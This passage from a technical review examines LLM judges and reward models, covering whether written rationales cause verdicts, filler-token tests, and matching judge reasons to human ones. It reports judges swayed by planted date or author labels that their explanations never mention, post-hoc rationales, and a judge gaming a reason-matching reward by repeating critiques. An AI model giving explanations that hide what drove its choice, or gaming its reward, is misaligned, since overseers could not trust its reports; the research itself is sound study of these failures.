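| RM-Bench, safety | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 82.1 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 81.0 | 90.5 |
| PrincipleBench, relevance | 94.9 | 79.7 |
| PrincipleBench, no repetition | 100 | 82.1 |

The gains were in mathematics, code and logic, with almost none on knowledge, the same pattern researchers found when they switched one judge's reasoning on and off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the losses on PrincipleBench occur because reasoning models have learned mainly from problems with correct answers, so they dwell on correctness even when the principle concerns something else. The judges also used different base models, Llama-3.3-70B for the one-token judge and Qwen3-32B for the reasoning judge,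 so the rationale may not account for all of these differences.

On JudgeBench, naming a well-chosen principle in the prompt, without any rationale, improved accuracy about as much as thousands of tokens of reasoning. The one-token judge scored 76.3%, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on similar data. The judge's score dropped to 70.9% when the prompt always named accuracy of information instead of the principle that best suited each category.

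The size of the gap between the two judges depends on whether one counts operations or time. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge writes 3,000. That judge then needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than twice the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ or so that the 70-billion-parameter judge needs. Most of the hundredfold gap in time arises because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write its own one after another, which uses the hardware inefficiently.

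### Judges with the same base and the same data

Several studies from 2026 compare scalar and generative judges built from the same base model or from models of similar size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

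Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two Qwen3 judges at each of five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered immediately. The judges chose the better of two short stories, and the labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict Reddit votes without writing any reasoning. At every size, the judge that reasoned first matched these labels more often. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 reasoning traces increased agreement modestly further.

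However, the immediate judge learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judge learned by reinforcement, earning a reward for each correct verdict. The training method made a large difference to the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, so testing imitation alone would have made written reasoning look much less useful. This judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

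*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in one model. The judge is trained to give a verdict with its first token, using a Bradley-Terry loss on the probabilities of "A" and "B". If the word "tie" follows the prompt, it reasons before choosing. The table gives accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3 trained on the same 20,000 examples.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
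|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, first token | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| 4B, reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| 8B, first token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| 8B, reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

A mixed mode, in which the 8B judge reasoned only when its first token was uncertain, reached 84.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench.

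No study from 2026 seems to have kept the data, base model and computation all equal, but these results allow a rough comparison at equal computation. A 4B judge that writes a rationale about as long as the prompt performs about as many operations as an 8B judge that only reads the prompt. The 4B judge with rationales was more accurate on all three benchmarks, averaging 81.5% against 77.6% for the 8B judge without them. Compared with the 4B judge without rationales, doubling the model size added 0.7 percentage points, while writing rationales added 4.6. However, the judge that wrote rationales also received an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and it would have used more computation than the 8B judge if its rationales were several times longer than the prompt.

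More training data can close much of the accuracy gap between judges that write no rationale and those that do. Wu and colleagues report results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models built on Qwen3 and trained on about 20 million preference annotations, a thousand times as many examples as their own judges had. The 4B version averages 81.4%, practically the same as their 4B judge with reasoning, and the 8B version averages 83.2%, one point below their 8B judge with reasoning. Skywork's developers paid for the annotations once, whereas a judge that writes rationales uses extra computation on every verdict.

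## Whether the rationale produces the verdict

When a model writes a rationale before giving its verdict, the verdict may already be determined before the writing starts. The rationale would then justify the verdict without affecting it, and any gain in accuracy would have to come from something else, such as the extra computation or the additional training that some of these models receive. Comparing accuracy with and without a rationale can't separate these explanations, so researchers alter the rationale and check whether the verdict changes.

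### Five ways to interfere with a rationale

In the cable bill example, the judge calculated that the bundle costs $16, found that the solution gave $8, and answered "No". The table lists five changes an experimenter could make and what the judge's answer after each change would suggest.

| Change | The judge still answers "No" | The judge now answers "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the critique off before the $16 | It had already settled on "No" | It needed the rest of the text |
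| Replace the critique with dots of the same length | It didn't need the words, though the extra tokens may have helped | It needed the words |
| Change $16 to $8 and let the judge continue | It ignored or corrected the error | It relied on the figure |
| Swap in a critique of another problem | It didn't need a critique of this problem | It needed the right critique, or followed the wrong one |
| Label the solution as an expert's work | The label made no difference | The label affected the verdict, so a critique that omits it is incomplete |

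The result on one item proves little, because unusual text can confuse a judge and verdicts also change by chance. Accuracy over many items is more informative. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time without a rationale and 78% with its own. If replacing the rationale with dots also gives 78%, the extra tokens are enough to produce the gain. If dots and critiques swapped in from other items both give 70%, the gain comes from what the judge wrote about each item.

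A rationale is faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the verdict. The first four tests instead measure whether the verdict depends on the rationale's text. A judge could do the cable bill calculation internally, settle on "No", and then write the calculation out. Cutting that critique short would not change the verdict, even though the critique accurately describes how the judge reached it.

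### The tests on multiple-choice questions

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran several of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions. They cut each piece of reasoning short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full text. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The table summarises both tests with a score that is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as the answer depends more on the text. Accuracy is in per cent.

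| Questions | Cutting | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When a mistake inserted into the reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

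Reasoning that influences answers does not necessarily improve them. The logic questions ranked second for influence in both tests, yet accuracy on them rose by only one point. If rationales correct 15 verdicts and spoil 14, they change 29 verdicts but produce a net gain of only one correct verdict.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on two. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. But a model can't use dots the way it uses a rationale. If it writes "16", it can read that figure back at its next step, whereas with dots it has to keep any intermediate result in its internal activity.

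### Answers that settle early

Newer reasoning models write far more than the roughly four sentences typical in 2023. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3 models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point on only 32% of the queries, which included multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and the choice of a software tool. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

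Some of those 760 tokens may have been useful checks that could have changed the answer but happened to confirm it. Nobody can tell during the reasoning that the answer has changed for the last time. Still, Datta and colleagues found that stopping early could save about 500 tokens per query but would lower accuracy by two percentage points.

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's final answer before it starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did this with a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Pushing that activity towards a different answer changed the model's answer. The model then sometimes wrote false premises that led to the wrong answer, or wrote true premises and gave the wrong answer even though it didn't follow from them.

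How much a model depends on its reasoning varies with the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning steps scored 54% for necessity on school arithmetic. Grok-4's reasoning scored 1.4% for faithfulness when it classified short texts as positive or negative. Many judging tasks are more like classifying tone than doing arithmetic, so judges may depend little on their rationales when they assess tone or style.

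### Filler that helps

The 2023 result on dots no longer holds for every model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten solved examples and had them answer new problems either immediately or after filler. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models, first without filler and then with filler that counts from 1 to 100.

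| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

Baseline ability explains part of the pattern. On arithmetic, the models that scored below 25% without filler gained at most three points with it, and GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. The models with large gains had baseline scores in between. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic, but its provider doesn't let researchers insert filler into a reply, so the model had to write the filler itself, which makes its gain harder to compare with the others.

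The kind of filler also matters. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with 17 kinds, including digits of pi and lists of animals. All 17 helped on a task that involved counting variables in code, but none helped on arithmetic. The kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten.

It is also unclear why filler helps. On multiplication without solved examples, Qwen3-235B still gained from filler when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using the question. Computation about the question can't explain that gain, so the filler may just have changed how the model distributed its attention. A filler test on a judge would need several kinds of filler, because another kind might help even if dots did not. Even a gain would not show that the judge had used the extra tokens to think about the item. The gains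 from filler were also small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

### Tests on judging tasks

These experiments mostly concern models that answer questions. No one appears to have published a filler test on an ordinary judge, or a test that gives a judge the rationale for another item.

The closest experiment is on fact-checking. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had LLaDA-8B read a claim with evidence from the web and decide whether the evidence supported or refuted it. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so an experimenter can fix the verdict and have the model write the justification, or fix the justification and have the model choose the verdict.

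LLaDA settled on a verdict within its first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Its accuracy was 86.2% when the prompt asked for the verdict first. Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had written a set share of the justification. Accuracy was about the same (86.6%) when that share was a quarter, but fell to 79.2% at half and 71.9% at nine tenths. The model often had the right verdict early and reversed it as it wrote.

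The text could change the verdict, even though the model didn't need it to reach one. When Devasier had the model justify a wrong verdict, 44% of the justifications argued for the right one anyway, and most of the rest defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic or invented facts. The model chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time when it used these justifications, compared with 97.1% when it used justifications people had written for the correct verdicts. Devasier hid words such as "true" and "unsupported" in the model-written texts, but a good argument for a verdict still makes the verdict easy to guess.

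The 57.3% is a weighted average of 73.4% on refuted claims and 17.2% on supported ones, which implies that about 71% of the claims were false. A model that always answered "refuted" would have scored about 71%, roughly what LLaDA scored with the longest delay. These results come from one small diffusion model writing justifications of about 48 tokens, so they may not apply to a judge that reasons at length.

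For ordinary judges, most of the evidence comes from changing the order of the verdict and the reasons. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave dialogues with faults such as repetition an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first. The reasons were similar either way. This suggests that the text can change the score, but not that it makes the score more accurate. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge built on OLMo2-32B agreed with people more when it gave the score before the explanation. Critiques from another model can also matter a great deal. In the earlier reward-model experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on reasoning questions and a weak model's lowered it.

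A judge's internal activity may also contain useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activity reached 84.6%. Part of the classifier's accuracy came from learning that shorter answers tend to win on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

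Mukherjee and Sitaram warn that finding information inside a judge doesn't show that the judge used it. They also edited the internal activity of 41 of the judges and found that changes a little over halfway through the network could flip the verdict. But the judges whose verdicts were easiest to change early in the network were not the ones from which the classifier recovered the most information. A written rationale might bring out some of the unused information, but they didn't test that in this comparison.

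### Labels the explanations leave out

Planting a cue is the only test that researchers have run on many judges. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false dates to pairs of answers. On 100 pairs answering factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. When the labels were swapped, GPT-4o chose the first answer 42% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned the dates.

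*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On creative writing, swapping the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and again no explanation mentioned them. On factual questions, two judges' explanations mentioned the cues more often. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, and swapping the dates moved its choices by 32 points.

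A model can mention a label without being influenced by it, though. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping that label moved its choices by only three points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, or repeat it and still decide on independent grounds. The date can also be relevant to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but this doesn't apply to short stories.

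In both studies, the judge chose first and gave its reason afterward, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The studies show that such explanations are a poor guide to what influenced the choice. Neither study tested a judge that reasons before it decides.

### The rationalization-bias study

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built a causal framework around the same kind of test. A judge sees fixed texts X and a cue C, such as a label, and returns a ranking r and an explanation e. They first define a faithful explanation by the condition

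Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

which means that the explanation tells us nothing more about the ranking once we know the texts. This is an odd definition. A judge without random sampling always gives the same ranking for the same input, so even an invented explanation would satisfy it. With sampling, an explanation that names the better summary reveals the ranking and fails, however honest it is.

In practice, Tapwal and colleagues test a different condition, which they call cue invariance:

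Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

Under cue invariance, changing the label should not change the ranking or measurable properties of the explanation. A judge that wrote "I chose this one because of its label" would fail this test even though it reported its reason accurately, so the test measures resistance to irrelevant cues more directly than it measures faithfulness.

The experiment used five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw each pair under five conditions: no labels; one summary labelled as a language model's and the other as a traditional program's; the same labels swapped; an impressive but meaningless badge; and swapped labels followed by a correction.

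Tapwal and colleagues also compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation. The second named four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, but its output format still put the verdict first. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge write notes with quotations, then score and rank the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the summary assigned the language-model label, first with the labels hidden and then with them shown.

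| Judge | Verdict, then explanation | Criteria named | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

With the first prompt, the labels shifted the judges' choices by 29 to 49 percentage points. Naming the criteria increased the shift to between 55 and 71 points, and Tapwal and colleagues conclude that it made the judges more susceptible. But with the labels hidden, the criteria prompt produced ties on 71% to 84% of the pairs, which left more choices for the labels to shift. With the labels shown, four of the five judges chose the favoured summary less often when the prompt named the criteria than when it didn't.

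The reversed labels should confirm that the judges were following the label, but the paper's results conflict. In one table, Gemma chose the first summary more often than it did with no labels (800 times against 540), while another table reports a shift of 24 points towards the second summary. The correction test gives clearer support. With the first two prompts, the judges changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, compared with 5% to 22% when they wrote the evidence first. Asking a second time may itself cause some changes, but to explain the difference, it would have to do so much more often with the first two prompts.

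The measurements of the explanations are harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same, and report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, distances that large would mean the explanations were nearly opposite in meaning, which is unlikely for two accounts of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a threshold, another measure they define.

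Having judges write the evidence first nearly removed the effect of the labels, which is the study's most useful result for judges that write before deciding. However, these judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and a judge that always answered "tie" would be completely unaffected by the labels. Testing the method on pairs where one summary is known to be better would show whether it also makes verdicts more accurate. Researchers could test whether the notes produce the verdict by altering the fixed notes and checking whether the scores change accordingly.

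### Right for the wrong reason, wrong for the stated reason

A judge can reach an accurate verdict and give an unfaithful rationale for it, or reach a wrong verdict and explain it faithfully. As an example of the first case, a judge comparing two explanations of the tides might pick the better one because it was labeled 2025, then write that it chose the clearer answer.

In one of Devasier's cases, by contrast, the stated reason did lead to the verdict, but the reason was wrong. The claim was that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, which is true. LLaDA had written a justification for the wrong verdict that gave the date as September 26. When the model had to choose a verdict from that justification, it judged the claim false.

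*C2-Faith* (2026) also separates faithfulness from correctness, but it calls a reasoning trace faithful if the trace supports its answer. A trace can do this without having produced the answer. For example, a judge might decide based on the label and then find a sound argument for its choice.

The judge that was right about the tides is good enough for a developer who only needs to know which answer is better, but its explanation would mislead one who reads explanations to improve a model. In the Barrett case, by contrast, the false date shows exactly where the judgement failed.

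## Comparing the judge's reasons with human reasons

A judge that chooses between two answers is right half the time even if it knows nothing, so some correct verdicts may owe nothing to the rationale. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose a judge knows the better answer for a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)/2

At 80% accuracy, k is 60%. The judge guesses on the other 40% of pairs and gets half of those right, so a quarter of its correct verdicts (20 out of 80) are lucky. At accuracy a, the lucky share of correct verdicts is (1 − a)/a, which is 11% at 90% accuracy and 43% at 70%.

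The share of correct verdicts that are lucky guesses falls quickly when there are more options. With four answers to choose from, as in most of RewardBench 2, only 8% of the correct verdicts from a judge with 80% accuracy would be lucky. This estimate assumes that a judge either reliably identifies the best answer or guesses at random. A real judge may be only somewhat better than chance on some items, and a misleading feature may make it worse than chance on others. But a judge writes rationales for its lucky verdicts too, and comparing them with the reasons people gave for the same choices might help identify those verdicts.

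### Flawed critiques behind correct verdicts

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' reasons with human reasons on HelpSteer3, the dataset in which several people explained each preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the core arguments in each judge's critique and in the human comments, then measured how much they overlapped. A critique with too little overlap counted as flawed. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and praised its structure, while the human objection was that the other answer contained historical errors.

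The table compares the measured share of flawed critiques with the share of lucky verdicts that the guessing model predicts from each judge's accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Predicted lucky share of correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 54% | 44% |

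The model predicts the order correctly but not the sizes. Claude's critiques may miss the human reasons even when Claude isn't guessing, for example because it relies on a surface feature that good answers usually have. The small judge has fewer flawed critiques than predicted, perhaps because something consistently misleads it on some pairs, which adds errors but no lucky successes. On mathematics problems, where a model has to produce the answer itself, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning.

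A cheaper method would be to ask another model whether a critique is sound, without giving it human comments for comparison. The same study tested this on 49 critiques that its team had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 36 critiques, GPT-5-mini on 24 and GPT-4o-mini on 13. When these models instead compared each critique's core arguments with the human ones, they agreed with the labels on 45, 42 and 36. GPT-4o-mini's 13 is far worse than guessing, but a model that approved every critique would also score 13 if 36 of the 49 were flawed.

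Other judges are also generous when rating reasons directly. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of explanations at 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely distinguished the explanations a reader could act on from the rest. A newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, was stricter on a different task. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), it accepted 247 rationales as grounded, and most human raters also accepted 238 of them. In 33 of its 42 disagreements with the raters, it rejected a rationale that they accepted.

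### Matching reasons one to one

A single label of "sound" or "flawed" doesn't show how many of the human reasons a judge found. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the reasons separately in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took 250 HelpSteer3 pairs from each of four areas (code, science, general questions and languages other than English) and had GPT-5 split the raters' comments into distinct reasons. GPT-5 kept specific faults that it could trace to the answers, merged duplicates, and dropped contradictions and remarks such as "Response 2 is better". The researchers kept pairs with three to seven reasons, 4.4 on average, and checked 93 of the lists by hand.

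Each judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model, Qwen3-235B, compares the two lists and gives each match between human reason i and judge reason j a score sᵢⱼ from 0 to 1. It gives 0 if the judge's reason is too vague to locate the fault, and 1 if the main point and its conditions agree. A matching π pairs each human reason with at most one of the judge's reasons, and the best matching has the total

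S = max over π of Σ sᵢⱼ

Without the one-to-one rule, a judge could write one broad reason and get credit for several human reasons at once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons matched over N pairs of answers:

consistency = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of human reasons for pair k.

The formula doesn't penalize reasons that match no human reason, so a judge could raise its score by listing more reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore make every judge list the same number, such as five, but they don't control how long each reason is. The fixed number also caps the score on some pairs, since a judge that lists five reasons can match at most five of seven human reasons, or 71%.

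### An advertisement with four human reasons

In one pair, a user asked for "powerful ads" for something called Tips. The request included the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100". Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags, and Answer B offered three under the heading "Under 100 Characters". The raters preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. The table shows which of the raters' reasons each model found.

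| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | no | yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | no | no |
| A goes over 100 characters, counting the hashtags | no | yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | no | yes |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |

o3-mini's selected reasons were that B labelled its slogans as under 100 characters, used emoji and separated its options clearly. The model relied on B's label without checking the length of either answer. Both models chose B, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them here.

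However, the human reasons can be disputed. The user didn't say whether the limit of 100 meant words or characters, and Wang and colleagues call it a word count elsewhere in the paper. Answer A has about 65 words in total. Its four slogans are each 95 characters or fewer without hashtags, but three exceed 100 with them. The last human reason is a fault in B, the answer the raters preferred. A judge therefore gets credit for noticing a fault that counts against its own verdict, so the score measures whether it noticed the same faults as the raters more than whether it decided for the same reasons.

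The best of the 19 models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. More accurate judges generally matched more human reasons, but some models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", without implying any intent to deceive. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals.

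### How good a standard human reasons are

The study doesn't report how one person's reasons would score against another's, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the judge's 0.4 and a perfect score comes from poor judging. Suppose a pair of answers has 12 equally valid reasons, and the judge and the raters each pick some of them at random. A judge that listed five valid reasons would match 5/12 of the human reasons on average, a score of 0.42, however many the raters gave. In practice, the overlap should be higher, because people and good judges should both favour the most important reasons.

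A valid reason that no rater mentioned gets no credit and takes up one of the judge's five places. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) avoids this problem by having a model check whether the rationale names any specific, substantive difference between the answers. But that check relies on a model's opinion, which was the weak point in the test on 49 critiques.

People may also leave out what influenced them. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which sympathy for one side seemed to sway real judges in a legal case, but they avoided mentioning it in their written reasons. A model that copied those reasons perfectly would reproduce the omission. Even when a model's reasons match a human's perfectly, they may not be what produced its verdict.

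The matching is fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with DeepSeek-R1, the models' scores hardly changed (an R² of 0.983, where 1 means that one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). But models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed moderately about how comprehensive pieces of legal reasoning were (an alpha of 0.41), while three human annotators barely agreed (0.09). Each model's scores were only weakly related to the human average.

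One of the published matches looks doubtful. The question was how to stop a Python program from adding certain imports. The raters objected that the first answer's method was not specific to those imports. The judge's reason was that the same answer didn't mention that the user might have to adjust imports by hand. The matching model counted these as the same reason.

The rules for matching can also change the results a great deal. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3, but had Gemini 3 Pro merge the human comments on each pair into one reference explanation. The same model then checked whether a judge's rationale named the decisive factors in that explanation. By this test, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had flawed rationales, compared with 26% in the earlier study. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 6%, but it had also written the reference explanations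 and done the checking.

These results don't fit the guessing model. GPT-5 with reasoning was right on 76% of the pairs. Under the guessing model, luck would account for 32% of those correct verdicts, but only 12% of them had flawed rationales. Most of its errors were probably not guesses. It may have had definite reasons for preferring an answer that the raters liked less, which would lower its accuracy without adding correct verdicts by luck.

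### Better reasons without better verdicts

Lai and colleagues also tested four pairs of judges with and without reasoning. The table's two columns show their percentages on HelpSteer3, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with flawed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5 → 76.0 | 20.5 → 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 → 79.9 | 15.7 → 12.5 |
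| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 → 72.5 | 44.8 → 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9 → 77.5 | 24.9 → 29.5 |

Accuracy changed by less than two points in every pair, but three of the four judges gave markedly or slightly better reasons. Reasoning could therefore be useful to someone who reads the rationale to improve a model, even when it barely changes accuracy. But the GPT-5 and Qwen rows compare separately trained models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Lai and colleagues also didn't fix the number of reasons, so a judge that mentioned more points had more chances to include the decisive one.

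Longer rationales alone seem to add few of the reasons that people give. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences and written reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, covering five criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. They tested 12 judges that wrote a rationale before each verdict. The judges assessed either all five criteria in one reply or each criterion in a separate reply. Using separate replies lengthened the rationales from 33 to 65 tokens.

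The researchers compared the texts with a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The longer rationales covered barely more of what people had written (a score of 31 against 29 out of 100), and much less of their content followed from the human reasons (13 against 23). Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that the additional sentences may have been valid points that the raters left out. But the verdicts also agreed less with human preferences, by 3.0 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). Splitting up the criteria changed more than the length of the rationales, but when the judges wrote no rationales, splitting lowered agreement by only 0.2 points.

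Asking for a rationale raised agreement by 1.4 points when judges assessed all the criteria together but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed them separately. Most of the improvement came from three weak judges, which gained 7.0 points on average and returned more verdicts that the researchers' program could read. Six of the other nine judges got worse.

In the same data, rationales for correct verdicts scored 36 to 39 on coverage of the human reasons. Rationales for wrong verdicts still scored 21 to 23, even though they argued for a different conclusion. Any two texts about the same pair of answers will share some content, so a modest overlap with human reasons is weak evidence of sound judgement.

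### Training a judge on reasons

If human reasons contain information that the bare preference lacks, a judge should learn more from both. Wang and colleagues tested this by training two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. They multiplied it by a score for the reasons called average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list:

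average precision = (1/n) Σ P(k)

Here n is the number of human reasons, P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match human ones, and the sum includes only the positions k where a match occurs. With four human reasons, matches in first and third place give a score of (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. The same two matches in fourth and fifth place give (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A wrong verdict scores 0, regardless of the judge's reasons.

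The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench results are the most persuasive because the benchmark's labels are based on checkable answers rather than raters' taste. For the larger model, the gain is 22 of the 350 pairs. That is statistically significant unless one judge was right and the other wrong on more than about 126 pairs, which would be a lot for two versions of one model.

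On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency rose from 25% before training to 37% with the combined reward, and fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward. On creative writing, with different raters, the combined reward raised consistency only from 24% to 25%, while the verdict-only reward lowered it to 17%. Much of the improvement on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from the judge learning which kinds of fault its raters tended to mention. The combined reward still led to higher consistency than the usual verdict-only reward in both tests.

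Verdict-only training also made the reasons shallower. The share in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, but fell to almost nothing with the combined reward. When training rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

Rewarding a judge for matching human reasons can also encourage pointless length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* first rewarded a judge for the share of human reasons it found, but the judge wrote far too many critiques and became less accurate on benchmarks. The paper then switched to a score that also penalises reasons with no human match. Late in a longer training run, the judge learned to repeat identical critiques, so the matching model had to be told to check for repetition.

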